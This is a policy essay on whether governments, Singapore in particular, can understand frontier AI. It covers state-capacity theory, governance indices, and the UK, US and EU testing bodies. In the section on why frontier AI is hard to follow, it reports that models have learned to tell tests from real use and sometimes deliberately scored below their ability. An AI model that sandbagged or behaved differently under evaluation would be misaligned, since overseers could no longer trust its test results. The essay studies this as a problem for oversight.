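# State capacity for understanding AI: government expertise, exposed economies and the case of Singapore

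## What it means for a government to understand AI

State capacity is a government's ability to decide on policies and carry them out. For artificial intelligence (AI), much of this ability depends on whether civil servants and members of parliament can follow frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, and work out what a new model means for their country early enough to act. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and other governments learn about them largely secondhand. The United Kingdom and the United States have set up public institutes to test them. Singapore, a city-state of about six million people with one of the world's most trade-dependent economies, has strong reasons to keep up but no domestic frontier developer to consult.

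### State, policy and absorptive capacity

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power, despotic and infrastructural. Despotic power is the range of actions that a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. A Chinese emperor had nearly unlimited despotic power but little means of reaching people who lived far from court. A modern democracy has much less despotic power, since it cannot execute people at will, but it has enough infrastructural power to tax wages at source. Combining the two dimensions gives four types of state: the feudal, weak on both; the imperial, with strong despotic but weak infrastructural power; the authoritarian, strong on both; and the bureaucratic, with strong infrastructural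 power but goals set by groups outside the state. Today's capitalist democracies come closest to the bureaucratic type.

State capacity now mostly means what Mann called infrastructural power. The concept is limited when applied to AI, because Mann attributed the state's strength to its centralized control over a territory, and most knowledge of frontier AI lies outside the territory of most states. For example, a tax office outside the United States may be able to find every employer in its own country, but it has no similar power over an AI laboratory in San Francisco.

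*What Is Governance?* (Fukuyama, 2013) focuses on the quality of a state's officials rather than the state's reach. It considers four ways to measure a bureaucracy: the procedures it follows, its resources and professionalism, the results it produces, and its autonomy, meaning its freedom from political micromanagement. Fukuyama rejects results as a measure and keeps capacity and autonomy as two separate dimensions. Together they explain why poor countries are advised to give their officials less discretion while rich ones try to give theirs more. Both dimensions matter for AI. A government will struggle to hire engineers if it isn't allowed to pay engineers' salaries, and those it does hire are of little use if their superiors soften every unwelcome finding before it reaches a minister.

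Policy capacity is a narrower idea. It covers the skills and resources that a government needs to analyse, manage and win support for policy. Wu, Ramesh and Howlett (2015), in *Policy Capacity*, laid it out as a grid, with three kinds of skill (analytical, operational and political) at three levels (the individual, the organisation and the wider system). Applied to AI, the nine cells look roughly like this:

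| Level | Analytical | Operational | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | An official who can read a test report and see what the test left out | A manager who can run a technical contract | An adviser who knows which ministry will object, and why |
| Organisation | A ministry with specialists and a habit of asking them | Budgets and posts that can move when priorities change | Officials whom the minister trusts with bad news |
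| System | Universities and laboratories with independent knowledge | Agencies that can act together | Public confidence in how the government handles technology |

The grid shows how uneven a government's capacity to understand AI can be. For example, a country may have excellent computer scientists in its universities (the bottom left cell) but no one in the ministry who would think to consult them.

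Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *Mapping scientific research on policy capacity*, a bibliometric analysis, found many near-synonyms, including administrative, governance and bureaucratic capacity, and no agreed way to define or measure them. The grid is therefore one of several reasonable ways to classify capacity.

The concepts of state capacity and policy capacity explain little about how an organisation learns something new. Absorptive capacity, a concept from the study of firms, is more useful for this. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) asked why some companies profit from research done elsewhere and others do not, and found that it depends on what the company already knows. A firm that does its own research gets inventions and, as a by-product, people who can recognise good ideas from elsewhere. A firm that stays out of a field for long enough loses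 the ability to recognise useful developments in it.

Zahra and George (2002) divided absorptive capacity into four steps: acquiring outside knowledge, assimilating it (understanding what it means), transforming it (combining it with what the organisation already knows) and using it. They called the first two potential capacity and the last two realised capacity, because many organisations study a subject at length without changing what they do. Applying the theory to ministries rather than firms needs some care, because a company that misses a new technology sees its sales fall, while a ministry may get no signal until something goes wrong, and perhaps not even then.

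### One ministry, four ways to fail

Suppose a developer releases a model that can find and exploit flaws in a common type of payment software with little human help. One country has a finance ministry, a central bank that supervises the payment system, and a few dozen banks, many of which run that software. What would it take for the news to change what these institutions do?

Someone in government has to acquire this understanding. When a developer releases a model, the finding that matters to a ministry may be deep in a long technical document published the same day, while the press covers the model's new voice. If nobody has the job of reading such documents, the ministry learns of the model from a sales presentation that omits the finding, or from a newspaper some months later.

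Suppose an official does read the document, which gives a success rate on a set of test attacks. To interpret that number, the official has to know whether the test systems resembled real banks, whether the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, and how much a human helped. Without this background, dismissing the finding as company hype and telling the minister that the banks are in imminent danger are equally easy mistakes to make.

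AI specialists are least equipped to take the next step alone. The finding is useful only to someone who also knows which local banks run the software, how long they take to install a security fix, and whether the supervisor's rules are based on the assumption that attackers need weeks to exploit a new flaw. The bank supervisors know these things, but they work in another building and do not read about AI. If the two groups never meet, the ministry gets a competent memo about a model but does not learn what the finding means for payments.

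The memo may still achieve nothing. Acting on it could mean giving banks a few days to install fixes instead of a month, which would cost them money and require a consultation. The minister might agree in principle, but the consultation could take a year, and the official who wrote the memo might move to the housing ministry in the meantime. The model that prompted the rule could be obsolete by the time the rule takes effect.

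Doing one step well does not make up for failing at another. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies maintain a standing "capability intelligence" function to track, among other things, how long models can work on their own, how they use tools and how reliable they are in particular fields. The proposal is sensible, but it addresses only the first step and part of the second. Xavier also insists on redesigning workflows and assigning responsibility, which comes closer to what the last two steps need, but directs this advice mainly at projects in which the government itself uses AI.

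### Understanding, using and regulating

A government understands AI when it can say what current models can do, how certain that assessment is, and what the consequences would be for the country. Understanding AI is separate from using or regulating it, although governments often present their use of AI as evidence that they understand it, and their rules as evidence of both. A department can buy a chatbot for its entire staff without being able to say what current models can do or how they would affect the country.

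A government body can understand AI without having the power to regulate it. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a trends report that drew on evaluations, or structured tests, of more than 30 frontier systems (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*). Few public bodies knew the models so well, but the institute is not a regulator and cannot stop a release.

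A government can also easily keep a rule after the understanding behind it has gone out of date. Several governments, and the European Union in its AI Act, decide which models deserve extra scrutiny partly by how much computing power went into training them. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts from around the world helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which a training threshold does not measure. Officials can therefore enforce the threshold correctly for years while it becomes a worse and worse guide to danger.

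*Learning as infrastructure* (Ballesteros, 2025) makes a related distinction between two things public servants should learn. Technical literacy means understanding how data and algorithms work and shape decisions, while institutional literacy means knowing how to buy, govern and audit the technology. Ballesteros cites Singapore's compulsory AI literacy course for all public servants as a sign of commitment, but adds that courses are not enough without lasting links to the universities and laboratories developing the technology. That seems right, because a course gives officials the prior knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal thought essential, but covers only what was known when it was taught.

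### Why frontier AI is hard to follow

Governments have learned to oversee complicated things such as medicines, aircraft and banks. Frontier AI differs partly because its developers hold much of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues write that developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose and how the model did in internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. Some of this secrecy is justified, for example to protect trade secrets and security. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so an official who tests every public model still hasn't seen the most capable ones. Outsiders can't rebuild a model to check a developer's account of it, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020.

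Even full access to a developer's test results would not be enough for a government to judge a model's safety, because the tests themselves are weak. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and in some experiments they have scored below their actual ability. Complete test results would still be useful to a ministry, but they are weaker evidence of safety than a crash test is for a car.

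A government's knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. In early 2025 AI agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) could reliably finish some coding jobs that take a programmer under ten minutes. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the figure at about half an hour. By December 2026 the strongest agents often finished software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. A briefing on AI agents from spring 2026 would have misled a minister by the autumn, and major legislation takes years to draft and pass.

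Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early, on thin evidence, may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for firm evidence may leave the public exposed in the meantime. Which course is better depends on the risk. A clumsy rule on labelling AI-generated pictures can be repealed, but a successful attack on a payment system cannot be undone. The dilemma is most difficult when both the harm and the remedy are hard to reverse.

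Xavier proposes making decisions conditional. A public body states in advance that stricter controls will follow automatically if a certain capability or pattern of incidents appears, and it reviews the whole arrangement every three or six months. This shortens the delay between learning and acting that made the finance ministry above fail. But a conditional rule works only if someone can tell when its condition is met. That depends on tests, which models sometimes distinguish from ordinary use, and on facts that developers sometimes withhold. Xavier presents the framework as a synthesis and does not test it on any government.

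The other remedy is to make developers disclose more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, though too recently for anyone to know how useful they are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, also asks policymakers to set up reporting arrangements for frontier developers, and says that policymakers need scientists' help to manage the risks soundly. It is unclear whether a state where no frontier developer has its headquarters would see the confidential part of such reports or only the public part.

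### How indices score capacity

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers who compare countries look for evidence of it in public documents. An early attempt, the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), covered 40 countries under six headings and found that developed countries were generally better prepared. Qiao and colleagues published a more detailed index in November 2026 for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation. It uses 130 yes-or-no questions to rate 24 countries on 22 indicators, in tiers that run from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D.

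The tiers do not come from adding up points. Each has its own conditions, and a country receives the highest tier whose conditions it meets. For the indicator on safety research and risk assessment they run as follows:

| Tier | What must exist |
|---|---|
| S | A national AI safety research body or programme, dedicated government funding, an official method for assessing risk, and a government research report since 2024 |
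| A | The research body and the report, together with either the funding or the method |
| B | Any one of the research body, the method or the report |
| C | Safety research by domestic institutions, or their participation in international research or joint tests |
| D | Not enough for tier C |

Qiao and colleagues treat S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds of the countries reach S or A on setting standards, nearly half on safety research, under 40 per cent on adversarial testing of models, and roughly a fifth on controlling how AI systems are deployed. One would expect this pattern if committees are easier to set up than laboratories.

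Singapore is one of 13 high-income countries in the sample, a group that does better overall than the rest. Qiao and colleagues report results for each indicator and chose not to combine them into national scores or a ranking, so Singapore has no overall place in the index. In their survey of national practice, they mention Singapore for its generative AI evaluation sandbox, which dates from 2023.

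The index has merits. Its criteria are public, so anyone can check them, and on some questions a country gets no credit for a rule without a record of enforcing it. However, two of the index's three leaders work at Beijing institutions, its contributors include Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu, and China is one of the countries it assesses. These ties would matter more if the index ranked countries.

A larger problem is what the tiers reward. The indicator on government organisation and resources includes a question about AI training for civil servants, but tier S, the top tier, does not require a yes, so a government could reach it without having trained any officials. On the indicator for coordination and regulation, a country can reach tier A with a coordinating body, a regulator and some published guidance, but no technical institute. The testing indicators give credit for results published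 by any domestic institution, including companies, so a country may score well because its firms understand their models even if its ministries do not. The assessment also relies on public evidence by design, and "no" means that the researchers found nothing. A government that briefs its ministers well but in confidence therefore scores lower than one that briefs them badly but publicises the briefings.

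Some of this is unavoidable. Fukuyama rejects results as a measure of state capacity and prefers to look at how government institutions work. The World Bank blog post *How can we measure state capacity?* contrasts his approach with that of Robert Rotberg and Craig Boardman, who want to judge states by what they deliver, in health or education for instance. Results are barely usable as a measure for AI yet, because a country that has had no serious AI incident may have a capable government or may have been lucky. The indices therefore examine institutions, and mainly the parts visible from outside, which are bodies and budgets. These show whether a government has given itself the means to acquire knowledge. It would take interviews and case histories to establish whether officials went on to assimilate and transform that knowledge, or whether it changed a decision. Xavier, discussing the OECD's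 AI index, similarly warns against mistaking indicators for a complete picture of how well a country governs. The same caution applies to the International Monetary Fund's preparedness index, which measures readiness to adopt AI.

### Singapore in outline

Singapore covers about 735 square kilometres at the tip of the Malay Peninsula, roughly half the area of Greater London. Around three in ten of its inhabitants are neither citizens nor permanent residents. It has almost no natural resources and depends on trade, finance, shipping and high-end manufacturing. Its exports and imports together are worth about three times its gross domestic product. A state this small and this dependent on trade must largely accept world markets, technologies and rules as others set them.

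The People's Action Party has governed without interruption since 1959, six years before independence. At the general election of May 2025 it won about 66 per cent of the vote and 87 of the 97 elected seats, and the Workers' Party won the other ten. Ministers say this continuity lets them plan over decades. Opposition politicians and outside critics answer that a parliament with so few opposition members does not test the government's thinking enough. Few dispute that Singapore has formidable infrastructural power, in Mann's terms, but there is disagreement over how far its leaders have to negotiate with anyone outside the state.

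Singapore's public service employs about 150,000 people in 16 ministries and more than 50 statutory boards, public agencies that have their own governing boards and more freedom in hiring. Many senior officials joined through government scholarships that required several years of service, and the elite Administrative Service moves its members between ministries every few years. Officials who rotate this way tend to know whom to call in another agency, which helps the government transform and use knowledge. But they have less time to become experts in a subject as technical as frontier AI, and those who do usually move to another posting soon afterward.

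## Specialist AI institutes inside government

A government that does not want to rely on a developer's claims about what a model can do has to test the model itself. Britain and the United States set up institutes to do this in 2023, and several other countries, including Singapore, have since followed. These institutes also advise government, and can do much of the acquiring and assimilating of information that the finance ministry in the earlier example struggled with. The ministry still has to work out what the results mean for its own banks.

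An institute's usefulness depends on four conditions, and a government can meet one without meeting the others. Its staff need the skill to design tests and notice when a result is misleading. They need access to models, ideally before release and without the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. They need independence from both the developers and their own ministers, or unwelcome findings will be suppressed. Finally, either the institute or a body that takes its advice needs the authority to act.

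### Hiring for the UK institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on the most advanced AI models, and in June it put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. Hogarth had to recruit researchers quickly because ministers were hosting an international AI safety summit that November. At the summit they made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) rather than a separate agency. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, DSIT's founding document for the institute, opens with the economic and medical gains that ministers expected from AI.

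In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. AI Now, a research group critical of the AI industry, pointed to the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and saw a turn towards military and national security uses of AI.

In its accounts for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) reported that the AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers. DSIT also called it the world's leading government capability in its field. The institute is part of DSIT, so the department is not a neutral judge, but few other government bodies rival it. The institute says it receives £66 million a year and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Many of its leaders came from the companies whose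 models they test. In mid-2026, its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had run OpenAI's governance team. The interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

Hiring such people on ordinary civil service pay would be nearly impossible. The civil service has a pay framework for its digital and data specialists, and the institute can place research posts outside it. In the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice for researchers who work on controlling AI agents, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Each offer has two parts, a base salary and a "technical allowance":

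| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The allowance lets the institute raise a researcher's pay substantially while keeping the base salary comparable to others in the civil service. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the entire difference in pay between them comes from the allowance. The allowance also costs the state less than an equal amount of salary, because the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base. At level 7, the contribution is about £21,600 a year, but it would be about £42,000 if it applied to the full £145,000.

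A senior researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times the institute's top rate, so pay alone does not explain how it recruits. The notice also offers access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, opportunities to publish and a direct line to the prime minister's office. These attractions depend on the institute's standing. A testing body that lost its access to models or its freedom to publish would probably start to lose staff.

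### One evaluation, from access to report

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the result as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the agency that houses the American institute. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a working attack from start to finish. Evaluations of this type go through much the same stages for any model.

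To test an unreleased model, the institute relies on an agreement that no British law requires the developer to sign. Whether the model's safeguards are on matters as much as when the institute gets access. Testing with them on shows what a member of the public could get the model to do. Testing with them off comes closer to showing what the model is capable of, and so what someone might get it to do after stealing it or finding a way around its safeguards.

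The testers then set the model up as an agent, with a command line and practice machines to attack. A poor set-up can make a strong model look weak, so testers try several set-ups. The UK institute publishes its own software for running such tests, Inspect, which DSIT describes as an international reference point. Government testing can also cause incidents, as it did in the United Kingdom in July 2026.

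A single attempt at a task proves little, because the same model may get a different result the next time. If a model succeeds with probability p, the standard error of its measured success rate over n independent attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 attempts and a true rate of one half, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 40 to 60 per cent. Halving the width of that interval takes 400 attempts. Attempts at the same few tasks aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty is usually larger.

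Testers then decide how much computing the agent may use before they stop it, a choice that readers of the final report seldom notice. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute warned that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate what frontier agents can do, especially newer ones. Its researchers had run frontier models at large budgets on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic work and healthcare. Across seven benchmarks, success rates rose by as much as 25 per cent with more computing, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, and the gains were largest in cybersecurity and software. Models also needed more computing for tasks that would take a human expert longer.

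The effect also changes estimates of a model's time horizon, a measure that many policymakers now quote. The time horizon is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which the model's success rate falls below half. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a budget of one million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) solves 70 per cent of two-hour tasks and 30 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon is between two and eight hours. With ten million tokens, it might solve 60 per cent of the eight-hour tasks, which would put its horizon above eight hours. The AI Security Institute found the same kind of shift in its own cyber tests and concluded that earlier estimates at lower budgets had been too low. It also pointed out the opposite mistake of continuing to pay for computing that no longer improves the result.

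The July finding suits an institute with a large computing allowance, so sceptics may discount it a little, but it is consistent with the weakness that Bengio and colleagues see in training thresholds. For a government with less money, a low-budget test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that breaks into the practice bank on a small budget has shown that it can do so, but one that fails might succeed on a larger budget. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

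After the runs, people have to read what the model did. An agent may have solved a task by trying every possibility, or failed because the task contained an error, and people can't tell this from the score alone. The testers then tell the developer what they found, so that it can fix weaknesses before release, and brief the rest of government. Some findings appear in the technical document that the developer publishes with the model, and some in the institute's own reports.

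Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models, which the assessment did not name, averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Such gaps do not last. The AI Security Institute found that two other recent Chinese models whose weights anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A good public report on a closed American model therefore gives every other government a few months' notice of capabilities that will soon be freely available.

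### The American center and its budget

The American institute also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it more towards national security and foreign models. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

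Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The advocacy group ARI (2026) noted in a letter to appropriators that NIST had $55 million that year for all its AI work. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, so it has about $15 million for the year.

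The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated the cost of the center's official tasks. It calculated that employing someone at $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, would cost about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, the appropriation would cover fewer than 30 people, with nothing left for computing. IFP then estimated the cost of each type of work: $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field, $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and foreign governments, and $3.5 million for bringing in outside expertise. Leadership, support staff, contracts and computing bring the total to $84 million.

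| Annual sum | What it represents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | FedScoop |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half the loan | IFP |
| $20 million | Amount in a House bill | FedScoop |
| $26 million | A minimal center running basic tests | IFP |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 | IFP |
| $84 million | A center able to carry out all its tasks | IFP |
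| About $100 million | Estimate by Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor | FedScoop |

The British institute's £66 million is worth about $88 million, close to the upper estimates, but IFP used the institute as one of its benchmarks, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. IFP also allowed only 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs for computing, which may be too little if the British warning about test budgets is right. Obernolte proposed raising the bill's figure to $100 million and then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need.

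IFP calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does. Comparing budget shares is not much help, though, because testing a given model costs about the same whoever does it. This puts small countries at a disadvantage, since Singapore would pay about as much as the United States for a thorough evaluation of the same model, out of a far smaller budget.

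Individual pay explains little of the difference between the two institutes. At October 2026 exchange rates, the British maximum of £145,000 is worth almost exactly the $195,200 at the top of the ordinary American scale, and NIST can exceed that scale for senior scientists. Britain has funded more posts. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told Congress that people qualified for this work can easily earn more in the private sector, and that the center should be able to recruit them for "tours of duty".

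### A center without a statute

No act of Congress sets out CAISI's duties. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would do so, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. In the meantime, an administration can rename the center, replace its head or change its tasks without asking Congress.

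In April 2026 the Trump administration removed the new director of the US AI safety agency, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* reported that the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, expected to name a permanent director within weeks, and that NIST's own director, Arvind Raman, was filling in. The post was still vacant in November.

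The dispute over publication began with an executive order of 2 June 2026. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that defends critical infrastructure to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Later that month Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House to object. Budd (2026) said that CAISI's public reports on the weaknesses of the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products, and asked officials to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible".

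Some of the center's work still came out after the reported order. The Kimi K3 assessment was published six weeks later, on 23 July. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a test of the chemistry risks that models pose, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as the first from one of the center's partnerships. On 24 November the center issued draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on testing how far AI helps people do things they otherwise could not, and invited comments until 22 February.

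Still, Congress was asking in August why reports on how safely particular systems performed had stopped. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, still reported that the center had "stopped publishing its research". That is too broad if taken literally. Most plausibly, the center may publish methods and findings on Chinese models, but not findings on named American models. The Kimi K3 assessment fits this reading, since it named the Chinese model and left its American rivals anonymous. The administration has not published its rules, so this remains an inference.

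### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy officers as well as technologists. Only some of them work on frontier models, so the total is not comparable with the British institute's 100 technical staff.

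The office has legal powers that the other two lack. It can demand documents from a developer, require access to a model for evaluation, and ask for changes to a model or its withdrawal from the European market. Since August 2026 the Commission can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to tell whether the office has enough engineers to use these powers well.

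### Testing the four conditions

CAISI has skilled technical staff but too few of them. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, credits it with some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. The article also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. OpenAI's technical document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by CAISI. The difference may reflect CAISI's smaller staff, though American testers may have reported findings that stayed classified.

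London and Washington both depend for access to models on agreements that developers can refuse to renew. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Within weeks the Commerce Department had deleted its web page on the new agreements without explanation. The June order asks companies to voluntarily hand over new models 30 days before release. The administration finalised a fuller testing framework in August but had not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* was published in September.

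Uneven access within government is a separate problem. One public body may have a model while the officials who need to know about it rely on news reports. According to IFP, the American agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve were calling bank chiefs to a hurried meeting about it.

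Critics of both institutes worry about their independence from industry. An institute that hires from AI companies and needs their goodwill to see the next model clearly risks capture, in which officials adopt the interests or outlook of the industry they oversee. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or assign to outsiders of their choosing. This is an overstatement, because governments also test models before release, but they see only what the companies give them. However, the British testers found weaknesses that developers then had to describe in print, which a captured body would not usually do.

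The two institutes differ most in their independence from politicians. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, former officials were telling the Associated Press that staff had been reporting to the White House informally. Some critics fear the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

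The British institute has no stronger legal protection. It is a directorate of a department whose minister could stop it publishing. So far ministers have funded it and let it speak freely. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the end of November its directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on the institute's own website (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). This freedom depends on habit and goodwill, and a future government could end it as quickly as the American one changed CAISI's position.

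Neither CAISI nor the British institute can block a release. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the British institute would gain binding powers, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A bank regulator, for example, would deal with a bank's use of AI. This leaves a gap for harms that do not involve a regulated user, such as those caused by a criminal using a downloaded model. A year later, Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

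### Whether testing works without power

The clearest example of how a well-staffed institute can still fail comes from Washington in mid-2026. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and CAISI's evaluations had little effect on it. Nobody in the government or the companies had a legal duty to take them into account. An institute with skilled staff and access to models has little influence if the people who decide can ignore its tests and secrecy prevents legislators and outside experts from knowing that they did.

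Defenders of the British approach can answer that an institute doesn't need a statute to have influence. Theirs has none, but it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, and shares its findings with regulators. Leung served as the prime minister's AI adviser while she was the institute's chief technology officer. In September 2026 she became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Developers also have a commercial reason to fix a flaw before their customers encounter it. These points are sound, but this kind of influence depends on particular people holding particular posts, and on test results that developers don't mind acting on. It would be much harder to exert if a finding meant delaying a profitable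 model by six months, and the British institute has no power to require a delay.

Legal power might also reduce an institute's access to companies. Companies may show more to a partner than to an inspector who can fine them, and they may have lawyers deal with the institute instead of engineers once a penalty is possible. This argument is reasonable, but nobody has good evidence for it yet. Some evidence will come from Europe, because developers that cooperate voluntarily in London now have to answer to the AI Office in Brussels. If they are just as open in Brussels, the argument will be much weaker.

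The case for secrecy is stronger than CAISI's supporters sometimes admit. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network is useful to attackers, and the June order gives cyber testing to bodies more powerful than a small office in a standards agency. The NSA can act on what it learns. But the government can withhold the method of an attack and still publish that a model can carry it out, along with the test budget and the margin of error. Budd asked for something like this when he urged the administration to let the NSA and CAISI work together while CAISI continued to publish what it could.

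On balance, the evidence suggests that an institute does not need regulatory power of its own if its findings reliably reach someone who has it. When they do not, publication is the main safeguard left, because it lets others see that officials have disregarded a warning. Publication also matters a good deal to countries other than the one running the test. A small state's bank supervisor does not attend the White House meetings and is not cleared to see the NSA's results, but can read a public report as soon as it comes out.

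## Technical expertise in Singapore's public service

A public report on a new model helps Singapore only if a Singaporean official can interpret it and pass it to someone with the power to act. The people who can interpret such reports and the people who can act on them mostly work in different organisations. Generalists from the elite Administrative Service run the ministries, and officials with legal powers over companies work at the regulators. Engineers work mainly at the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), and safety researchers work at a university. In 2026 GovTech began to replace part of its workforce, and in November the prime minister called for policymakers and technologists to work together much earlier.

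### The Administrative Service

The Administrative Service is a corps of a few hundred officers who fill most of the top posts in government. Most start young. The Public Service Commission, an independent body, awards scholarships to school leavers of about 18 based on their grades, interviews and psychological tests. Many study abroad. After the scholars have completed a few early postings, the commission assesses the strongest again and decides whom to appoint to the Service. Officers can also join mid-career.

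Promotion favours officers with broad experience. The service has long rated officers partly on their "currently estimated potential", the highest post their superiors think they could one day hold. It borrowed this method from the oil company Shell in the 1980s. An officer who does well in health, then transport, then trade shows that kind of potential more easily than one who spends 12 years on a single technical subject.

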